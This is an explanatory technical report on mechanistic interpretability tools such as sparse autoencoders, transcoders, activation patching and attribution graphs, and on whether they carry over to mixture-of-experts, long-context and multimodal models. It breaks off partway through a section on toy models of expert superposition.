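# Interpreting mixture-of-experts, long-context and multimodal models

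## How interpretability tools work, and what the three architectures change

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Training sets the network's weights (the numbers it computes with), so nobody decides in advance what each part does. Researchers look for pieces of the computation that a person can name, such as a unit that becomes active on Polish surnames, and then try to work out how those pieces combine to produce an output. They developed most of their methods on small language models such as GPT-2, which take in only text, handle short passages and run the same weights on every word.

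Many current models differ from GPT-2 on each of these points, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B differs on all of them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model uses about 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token and accepts images alongside text. Its score on one long-input test falls from 97.3% at 32,000 tokens to 89.8% at 128,000. Whether the older methods explain such a model correctly depends largely on what each method assumes.

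### The dense transformer

Nearly all of these language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) for each. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, distinguish by their reach: attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part processes information within one position. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, the two steps at layer $l$ and position $t$ are

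$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x^{(l,t)};\, x^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{FFN}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. At the last layer, then, the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the heads and feed-forward layers added on the way. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a plain sum, they can ask how much any one component put into it.

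An attention head compares a query vector $q_t$ from the current position with a key vector $k_s$ from each position $s$ up to and including $t$, and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then transforms the vector at each position with a separate matrix, which determines what information the head copies, and adds up the results in proportion to these weights. The weights make up the attention pattern, which determines the positions the head copies from.

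The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. In most current models, it computes $\mathbf{h} = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$ and outputs $W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{h}$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish is a smooth nonlinear function. The entries of $\mathbf{h}$ are usually called neurons, as in *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). A transformer is dense when every token passes through the same feed-forward weights in each layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by another matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

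### Features, superposition and learned dictionaries

Neurons are hard to use as the unit of study because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents features (properties of the input or of the computation) as directions in its activation space and stores more features than the space has dimensions, so individual neurons don't correspond to single features. This is possible because a $d$-dimensional space has only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions but can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once.

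One can measure how far a concept smears across neurons with k-sparse probing. The researcher collects tokens that show the concept ($y=1$) and tokens that do not ($y=0$), computes for each neuron the gap between its average activations,

$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|,$$

keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest gaps, and trains a simple linear classifier on those alone. If the classifier does well at $k=1$, a single neuron predicts the concept. If it needs 64, the model has spread the concept out. Herbst and colleagues ran this test for 58 concepts on 12 models, with $k$ from 1 to 64. A probe of this sort shows that the information is present, which is weaker than showing that the model makes use of it.

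A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition without a list of concepts drawn up beforehand. It is a small network that takes an activation vector $y$, expresses it through a few active units from a very large dictionary, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative entries to zero, TopK keeps only the largest few, and training reduces the squared error $\|y-\hat{y}\|^2$. Each entry of $f$ is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature. The dictionaries can be very large. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one with $2^{20}$ latents, just over a million, for each of three layers of a single model. To label a latent, a person or another language model reads the passages on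 which it is most active and describes what they have in common.

A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It takes the input $x$ of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it on

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{FFN}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1,$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the prediction, $z(x)$ holds the latent activations and the second term penalises having many of them active. The benefit shows up when one traces how latent $i$ in an early layer influences latent $i'$ in a later one. The direct contribution at a given position is

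$$z_i(x)\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}\big),$$

with $f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}$ the vector that latent $i$ writes to the residual stream and $f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'}$ the vector that latent $i'$ responds to. Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second comes from the weights and holds for every input. With an SAE on either side of a feed-forward layer, by contrast, a researcher may establish that a latent for Polish surnames activated some later latent on one prompt, and still have no idea whether English surnames would have done the same.

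Transcoder latents seem no less interpretable than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. The models in these comparisons had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

### Activation patching

Dictionaries describe what a model represents. To find out which components cause an output, researchers use interventions such as activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The researcher saves activations from a clean run, runs the model on a slightly altered prompt (the corrupted run), and then repeats the corrupted prompt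 with one activation restored from the clean run (the patched run).

Take "The capital of France is" as the clean prompt and "The capital of Italy is" as the corrupted one. The measure is the logit difference, $LD = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$. Suppose that it is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The researcher now reruns the Italy prompt and replaces the output of one attention head, at the word "is", with the output that the same head gave on the France prompt. Suppose that the logit difference rises to 2. The normalised effect is

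$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{6-(-4)} = 0.6,$$

so this head alone restores 60% of the preference for Paris. (The numbers are invented.)

Repeating the patch on the residual stream, one layer and one position at a time, shows where the information travels. Before the first layer, restoring the vector at "France" gives exactly 1, since the prompts differ nowhere else, and restoring the vector at "is" gives 0. After the last layer, restoring "France" gives 0 and restoring "is" gives 1. Between those layers, attention heads must have moved information about the country, or its capital, to "is". A set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour in this way is called a circuit.

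The results of activation patching depend on the procedure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary for it. The two tests can disagree. The guide also recommends measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, because most patching effects add up roughly linearly in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Results also depend on whether researchers corrupt the prompt by swapping the key word for another or by blurring it with random noise. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did, and they suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur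 in ordinary use.

Every patch costs a full run of the model. Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with an estimate from calculus. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one activation $a$ in the run that receives the patch, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch would make. Then

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) \;\approx\; \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta$$

Two forward passes give $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. The estimate uses only the slope at the starting point, so it omits any curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the resulting error to the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the GPT-2 measurements of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), just four components account for 80% of the total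 error.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how active latents influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the method its present form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train cross-layer transcoders, whose latents take their input at one layer and help predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones, and then replace the model's feed-forward layers with the transcoders. Without further correction, the largest transcoders they trained for an 18-layer test model reproduced the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. For any single prompt, they correct the mismatch by adding the remaining errors back in as separate "error nodes" and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run.

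Once everything else is frozen, the influence of one latent on another is linear. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top} J\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $J$ collects all the linear routes between the two through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. (This is the formula for ordinary single-layer transcoders; the cross-layer version sums over the layers a latent writes to.) The incoming edges of a latent add up to its input before the activation threshold. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune, typically cutting the nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

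In one of their examples, the model completes the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG" after the prompt supplies the N. The graph shows three paths to the output, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents that promote the first letter of each word. It shows almost nothing for "National". The researchers guess that this word acts mainly by steering attention, which the graph can't show because attention is frozen. Kamath and colleagues later added a method for explaining attention patterns through the latents that produce them. More fundamentally, the substitute's error nodes guarantee that its output matches the original's, but not that it uses the same mechanism. The researchers therefore check a graph by changing latents in the real model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow.

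### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. A small network, the router, scores all $N$ experts for the token at hand. The layer keeps the $k$ highest-scoring ones and outputs

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = 0 \text{ unless expert } i \text{ is among the top } k,$$

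where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its gate weight, which the model derives from the router's score. Developers like the design because it lets them add parameters without adding much computation per token.

Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every token and adds its output to the sum. The configurations below come from *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). "Width" is the number of neurons in one routed expert.

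| Model | Routed experts | Active per token | Shared expert | Width | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | One | 704 | Mixed local and global |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | None | 768 | Full in every layer |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | None | 2,880 | Mixed local and global |

Choosing 8 experts out of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in each layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo and colleagues found that the gate weights, which sum to 1, decline gradually with rank. At layer 30 they average 0.231 for the top-ranked expert, 0.169 for the second and 0.074 for the eighth. The experts are also narrow. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, point out that a Gemma expert with 704 neurons can only write into a 704-dimensional part of a residual stream with 2,816 dimensions, so the choice of expert already restricts the possible outputs.

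Without load balancing, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster and attracts still more, leaving the others underused. Developers commonly counter this by adding a penalty proportional to $N\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is its average router probability. Another method raises the scores of neglected experts by a small adjustable bias. Neither method rewards an expert for handling tokens that a person would group together, so what experts specialise in has to be determined empirically.

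### Long inputs

A head in a standard attention layer computes a weight for every pair of a token and a token at or before it. A prompt of 5 tokens has 15 such pairs per head in each layer, and one of 128,000 tokens has about 8.2 billion. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) surveys ways around this quadratic growth. Some, such as FlashAttention, compute the same result but organise the work better on the chip, so that memory grows in proportion to length, although computation still grows with its square. Other variants change which tokens a head can attend to, and these matter more for interpretability.

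Sliding-window attention limits each head to the most recent tokens. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses a 1,024-token window and has five sliding-window layers before each global-attention layer. Only 5 of its 30 layers can therefore connect distant positions directly. On a 128,000-token input, a windowed head computes about one-sixtieth as many attention weights as a global head. Information from far back must pass through a global layer or move forward by at most one window per layer.

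Sparse attention lets a head attend across the whole input, but only to positions selected by a fixed pattern, such as every $n$-th token, or by content. Linear attention avoids pairwise comparison by replacing the exponential in the attention formula with a product $\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_s)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed transformation. The model can then keep the sum over earlier tokens as a running summary whose size does not depend on the input's length. State-space models such as Mamba use a different method but also keep a fixed-size state, which they update token by token. Neither linear attention nor state-space models compute a table of attention weights that a researcher could inspect or freeze. Singh rates Mamba and the linear method Performer lower on component-level interpretability, though the ratings are his alone and partly reflect how few tools exist for such models.

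### Images and sound

Most multimodal models attach an encoder for each kind of input to a language model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3 4B, which resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches. A vision encoder, itself a transformer, turns the 4,096 patches into vectors, each of which can include information from the rest of the image. The model pools these into 256 vectors. A projector (also called a connector), often a single matrix, then converts them to the width of the language model's residual stream, here 2,560 numbers. The resulting image tokens occupy positions in the sequence as words do, but are not drawn from a vocabulary. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, whereas text tokens attend only to earlier tokens. Gemma 4 keeps the same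 general scheme and lets the user set the maximum number of tokens per image, from 70 to 1,120.

Sound differs mainly because it is a stream. The two smallest Gemma 4 models use an audio encoder that starts from the energy in different frequency bands and works in 40-millisecond chunks. At one token per chunk, a minute of speech takes 1,500 tokens. A spoken "France" lasting half a second takes about a dozen, and a chunk may not begin where the word does. The Gemma encoder passes continuous vectors to the language model. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) presents Audex, a model that extends its vocabulary from 131,072 to 205,312 entries to make room for audio tokens.

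A few recent models have no separate encoder. Gemma 4 12B turns raw image patches of 48 by 48 pixels and raw 40-millisecond stretches of waveform into tokens with little more than a matrix multiplication. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that in the first 12 of Gemma's 48 layers, the vectors at image and audio positions hardly change when the accompanying text changes. The language model's early layers seem to do the encoding instead, with no architectural boundary separating them from the later layers.

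### What the tools take for granted

Researchers developed all of the tools above on dense text models, and the tools rely on four assumptions that hold automatically for those models.

These tools assume that the same weights process every token. A transcoder imitates one function, and a probe reads one fixed set of neurons. In an MoE layer, a neuron has no activation for tokens that the router sends to other experts, so Herbst and colleagues had to restrict each probe to tokens that reached the expert in question. Patching has the same problem because an expert that runs on the France prompt may not run on the Italy prompt, leaving no activation to overwrite.

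Small edits should also have smooth effects. Attribution patching depends on this because it estimates the effect of a patch from gradients, and the estimate can be wrong even in a dense model. When an attention weight is close to 1, its gradient is close to 0, so the estimated effect is almost zero even for a patch that may redirect the head completely. *AtP* (2024) fixes this case by recomputing the attention weights exactly. Other failures are harder to foresee. For one robot-control model, π0.5, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between the estimated and measured effects ($r = 0.089$). Top-$k$ routing adds sudden jumps because, with $k = 8$ for example, the eighth expert drops out as soon as a ninth outscores it.

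The third assumption is that prompts are short. Researchers choose sentences of about a dozen words in which they know each token's role, patch each position in turn, and inspect the resulting graph by eye. With around a hundred active latents per token position, a graph over 100,000 tokens would have about ten million nodes before pruning. A circuit found on a one-line prompt also may not be the one the model uses when the same fact appears in the middle of a book.

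Finally, the tools rely on inputs made of discrete words that can be swapped one for one. "France" and "Italy" are each a single token in most vocabularies, so two prompts that differ only in that word line up position by position. Images have no such pairs, because replacing a cat with a dog changes many patches at once, and the encoder then spreads the difference to image tokens elsewhere in the picture. In speech, a replacement word may last longer and shift every token after it. Researchers can still corrupt such inputs with random noise, but this has the drawbacks that Zhang and Nanda found for text. Labelling is also harder, because a person can't read an image token the way they can read a word.

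It is mostly unknown how well these assumptions hold in the largest commercial systems, because closed laboratories tend not to publish their architectures. In a June 2026 ranking of chat models, Google DeepMind listed total and active parameters for the open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, but had to leave those columns blank for Claude Fable 5, the closed model at the top. Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they had access to it as Anthropic researchers. The library that Anthropic released to outsiders, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), works on open-weight models. Most of the evidence comes from such models, notably Gemma and Qwen.

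## Three views on whether the tools carry over

Researchers disagree about how much these mismatches matter. Some expect the existing tools to work on the new architectures after engineering changes (the carry-over view). Others expect mixture-of-experts models to be easier to read than dense ones, because routing separates computations that a dense layer mixes (the readability view). Still others think researchers must redefine the units they study and the way they measure causes (the redefinition view). The grouping is this report's own. Few authors take a position on all three architectures, and several hold parts of more than one view.

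### The carry-over view

The case for carrying the tools over rests on the residual stream, which all these models share. Herbst and colleagues call its additive structure the key property behind attribution methods, which divide an output among the components that produced it. If one holds the final normalisation factor (RMS) at its recorded value, the logits at a position are

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}\, W_U \Big( x^{(0)} + \sum_l \Big[ m_l + \sum_h a_{l,h} \Big] \Big),$$

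where $W_U$ is the model's last matrix, $x^{(0)}$ is the original token vector, $m_l$ is the output of feed-forward layer $l$ and $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer. In an MoE layer, $m_l$ is itself the sum $\sum_i g_i E_i(x)$. The formula therefore gains one term for each active expert, and that expert's direct contribution to the logits is $\frac{1}{\text{RMS}} W_U\, g_i E_i(x)$. Long inputs and images add more positions, but the arithmetic at each position stays the same.

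An earlier worry was that the tools would not carry over to larger models. In 2023, the best-known circuit in a language model came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a dense Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how Chinchilla picks the letter A, B, C or D in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer. They could not have studied this in a smaller model, because the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the level of chance, while the full model scored 68%.

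Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and a feed-forward layer, for a total of 5,200 components. Because the logits are a sum, one run per prompt gave each component's direct contribution. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

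The researchers had less success explaining what these components compute. Several heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it, and they seemed to find it by something like its position in the list. A simplified version of the heads worked as well as the original on ordinary questions, but recovered only a third to a half of the loss when random capitals replaced A to D. The effect of patching a component also tracked its direct contribution only loosely, perhaps partly because later components compensate for the patch. The Chinchilla results are therefore good evidence that the tools can locate important components in a large model, but weaker evidence that they can explain them. Chinchilla is also dense and text-only, and the prompts were short.

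On this view, the main obstacle with long inputs is the amount of compute required. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, note that running a model once per component can take a prohibitive amount of compute in large models and long contexts. They add that gradient-based approximations work well in practice. They also cite methods that transferred successfully from transformers to some state-space models. But they treat transfer in general as an open question, because most of the research had covered only convolutional image models and BERT- and GPT-type text models.

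### The readability view

In the same review, Sharkey and colleagues were cautiously hopeful about MoE models, writing that experts "may become individually interpretable" if there are enough of them and few enough are active at once. The argument is that routing could reduce superposition. A dense layer has to handle all of its features with one set of neurons, whereas a router can send tokens that need different features to different experts. Features that never share an expert can't interfere inside one, although they can still interfere in the residual stream, where the experts' outputs are added together. The review also warned that many attempts to train models for readable activations had reduced performance and let superposition return.

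*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this reasoning on toy models. Each model is trained to compress a list of independent features, most of them zero, into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. One dense model had 6 dimensions for 20 features. The MoE version divided the 6 dimensions among three experts and used one expert per input. The two models represented similar numbers of features, 10 and 8 respectively. Any feature could interfere with any other in the dense model, but only with features in the same expert in the MoE model.

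The researchers measured superposition as the number of features per dimension in models with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. For a dense model with weight matrix $W$ and $m$ dimensions, this is $\|W\|_F^2/m$, the sum of the squared weights divided by $m$. For an MoE model, it is an average over experts, weighted by use. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts increased from 4 to 10 to 20. The dense model also reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the MoE models, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

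These results support the readability view less directly than they may seem. The 100-feature comparison kept the share of experts active at once between a fifth and a quarter, so it shows the effect of splitting a layer into more and smaller experts. The experiments that varied the share used only two or three features. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean low superposition, which does not guarantee that any single neuron stands for one concept.

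Herbst and colleagues extend the argument to real models. Using probes, they found that neurons in experts were less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. In their plain-language summary, they make the boldest claim for this view, suggesting that the trend towards sparser routing is making AI "more transparent by design". If they are right, researchers could label whole experts and avoid much of the work of training dictionaries. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) instead redesigns the router to favour experts with more interpretable activations.

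### The redefinition view

Sharkey and two co-authors later argued in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) that individual experts "may simply be the wrong unit of analysis". They proposed studying the path instead, meaning the sequence of experts that a token visits from layer to layer. In one demonstration, they followed 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the top-ranked expert at each layer. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce what follows and colons in clock times took visibly different paths, even though the token was the same.

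A path can carry much more information than one expert. The router's scores are a linear function of the residual stream, $s_l = R_l^{\top} h_l$, so a router with 32 experts, as in gpt-oss-20b, can respond to at most 32 directions. Its top choice sorts tokens into 32 groups, while the top choices over nine layers allow $32^9$ paths, or about 35 trillion. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the residual stream the router reads changes substantially between adjacent layers, so each layer's choice uses different information.

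However, very fine sorting tends to produce tidy groups whatever the criterion. Ye and colleagues split each vector into the part that the router can read and the part that it can't, then clustered tokens across layers 8 to 16 on each part separately. In both cases, at least 95% of the clusters passed an automated check for interpretability. But ten tokens from a cluster based on the router-readable part included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the other part, whose clusters mostly repeated a single token. The router-readable part therefore seems to group tokens by function more than by spelling.

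It is less clear whether the specialisation comes from the experts themselves. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) describes experiments that force tokens onto chosen paths and measure how the output changes. It also mentions rival work that attributes apparent specialisation to the geometry of the hidden states, the vectors that the router reads. If that work is right, a path would summarise the residual stream, and its label would reveal little about what the experts on it compute.

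The redefinition view also concerns causal measures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, point out that replacing one expert changes the input to later routers, which may then select different experts. Gradients do not capture the jump in output that such a switch can cause. They compared natural routing, in which later routers choose again after an edit, with fixed routing, in which later layers keep the experts from the original run. Under fixed routing, an estimate based on gradients and second derivatives became nearly exact.

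A defender of the carry-over view can argue from the same experiment that most of the typical effect may not depend on later switches in routing. Under fixed routing, the average size of the effects was 91.2% of its natural-routing value in Qwen3.6 and 92.8% in Gemma 4. However, two sets of effects can have the same average size even if different edits matter most in each.

Some of these authors don't fit neatly into one of the three views. Chaudhari and colleagues expect MoE models to be more interpretable than dense models, but say that one can't explain them "through the same lens." *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, a tool carried over from dense models, to explain routing, but rejects the idea that each expert covers a single domain.

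### Evidence that architecture matters

The practical importance of this dispute depends largely on how much architecture affects what the tools find. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a large difference between two families of dense text models. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, 28 query heads share 4 key-value heads.

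Venkatesh studied three models from each family, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of circuit. In name tracking, the model has to complete "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". In induction, it has to continue a repeated pattern, so after A, B and later A again, it should predict B. In factual recall, it has to produce facts such as the capital of France. For each task, he disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage.

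| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Induction | no working circuit / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Facts that the model itself knows | 135 / 36 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Facts that the whole family knows | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Venkatesh summarises this as circuits of one or two heads in Qwen2.5 and tens to hundreds in Pythia, but the numbers are less stark. Name tracking takes only two to five heads in Pythia, and induction takes up to six in Qwen2.5. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's table lists one head, but its text at one point gives eight. Still, size alone can't explain the gap, because Pythia-1.4B needed 50 heads on the shared facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is nearly the same size, needed one.

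Attention design may not explain it either. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizers (the rules that cut text into tokens) and training recipes, and the factual prompts were formatted differently for each family. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the cause would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

The counts may also compare unlike things. Disabling one key-value head in Qwen2.5-7B disrupts seven query heads at once, a quarter of the layer's total. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer, where damage could disrupt every later layer. Venkatesh disabled heads in other layers as a control and found no harm, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

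The study gives some support to each view. The same procedure ran on both families, which is consistent with the carry-over view. If the study's explanation is right, a design meant to save memory also made circuits more compact, which fits the hope behind the readability view. But "one head" was a different unit in each family, which supports the redefinition view.

### What each view predicts

| | Carry-over | Readability | Redefinition |
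|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Dictionaries explain an expert's output about as well as a dense layer's | One short description fits each expert, and fits better as routing gets sparser | Single experts mix unrelated jobs; paths or other groupings are cleaner |
| Patching | Fixed and natural routing give similar results, and gradient estimates need only modest corrections | A few experts with fitting descriptions carry most of an effect | Expert switches change which components look important |
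| Long inputs | Circuits from short prompts persist, and cost is the obstacle | Experts keep their roles at any length | Circuits change with length, or call for units larger than one token position |
| Images and text | The two share features, so tools built on text also work on image tokens | An expert keeps its role across both, or clearly specialises in one | Image tokens need their own units and their own kinds of edit |

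Most entries for long inputs and images extrapolate from the reasoning in papers that studied neither. The views also overlap, so one result can support two of them.

Evidence about experts mainly helps decide between the readability and redefinition views. Suppose an expert is best described as "closing brackets in LaTeX". For the readability view to hold, that description must predict when the expert runs on new text, and disabling the expert must hurt bracket-closing more than other tasks. If the best description is instead a list of unrelated topics, that counts against the readability view but not much against the carry-over view, since dictionaries are meant for such mixed units.

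For patching, the views that differ more sharply are that the method carries over and that it must be redefined. The test is whether the same components rank highest under fixed and natural routing, and whether estimates that take little compute also identify them.

To test these views on long inputs, researchers would need to trace the same task at several lengths. If the circuit stayed the same at 100 and 100,000 tokens but took a great deal of compute to trace, that would support the carry-over view. Long inputs are a weaker test of the readability view, because a router chooses experts separately at each position.

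A latent that is active on both the word "dog" and a picture of a dog would support the carry-over view only if changing it altered the model's answers in both cases. Yang and colleagues have adapted circuit tracing to image inputs in Gemma 3 4B. But that model is dense, so their work doesn't show how well the tools would work when image tokens also pass through a router.

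## Evidence that individual experts have readable roles

The older way to look for roles is to count which experts the router selects for which kinds of text. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and runs two of them on each token. Its developers checked whether any had specialised in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. In an analysis republished as HackerNoon's *Routing Analysis Reveals Expert Selection Patterns in Mixtral*, they counted selections in the first, middle and last layers on different parts of The Pile, a large collection of text. They were surprised to find no obvious patterns by topic.

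The developers of OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64 experts per layer, came to a different conclusion about their own model. *OLMoE* (2024) defines the specialisation of expert $E_i$ in domain $D$ as the share of the domain's tokens that the router sends to it:

$$\text{specialisation}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

If the router ignored the domain, each OLMoE expert would receive about 12.5% of the tokens. On specialised text, many experts received far more or far less than that, and one in the first layer received nearly every token from scientific papers. The shares were much more even on general web text. In Mixtral, they were close to the 25% expected by chance in every layer and domain. The OLMoE team suspects that Mixtral's developers made its experts from copies of a dense model, which would have left the experts less room to diverge. Mixtral also has fewer and much wider experts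 (8 with 14,336 neurons each, against OLMoE's 64 with 1,024), which may matter as much.

Counting which text activates each expert couldn't settle whether experts have readable roles, partly because the answer depends on how one labels the text. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model in which most experts had no marked preference for a broad domain or a programming language. Preferences were fairly clear for natural languages and very strong for certain tokens, which went to the same few experts whatever the context. An apparent preference for a domain can also be a preference for its vocabulary. In layer 7 of OLMoE, code and scientific papers often activated the same experts, one of which favoured measurement terms such as "GHz" and "sq". Other experts in that layer favoured religious words, place names or words for family members.

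The formula also doesn't account for how many tokens an expert receives from other domains. An expert that received every token of scientific text and half of all other tokens would score 100% on science without specializing in it. An expert can also run but contribute little, because its output may be close to zero.

Even an untrained router would produce skewed counts, because it still sends similar vectors to the same experts. In *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi found that models with a frozen, randomly initialised router performed about as well as models with a learned one. The experts might adapt to whatever they receive, but finding out would require looking inside them.

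Researchers still disagree about whether individual experts specialize in topics. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports domain-specific experts in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. It also uses this finding to develop a method that steers a model towards a domain without retraining it.

### Why routing might separate features

The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues offer a reason to expect cleaner experts. As the previous section described, features in different experts can't interfere with one another, and dividing the same dimensions among more experts reduced superposition. Each expert $e$ compresses a list $x$ of $n$ features to $m$ numbers with a matrix $W^e$ and rebuilds the list with the same matrix:

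$$\hat{x}^e = \text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top W^e x + b^e\big)$$

Training reduces the squared error, with more important features counting for more.

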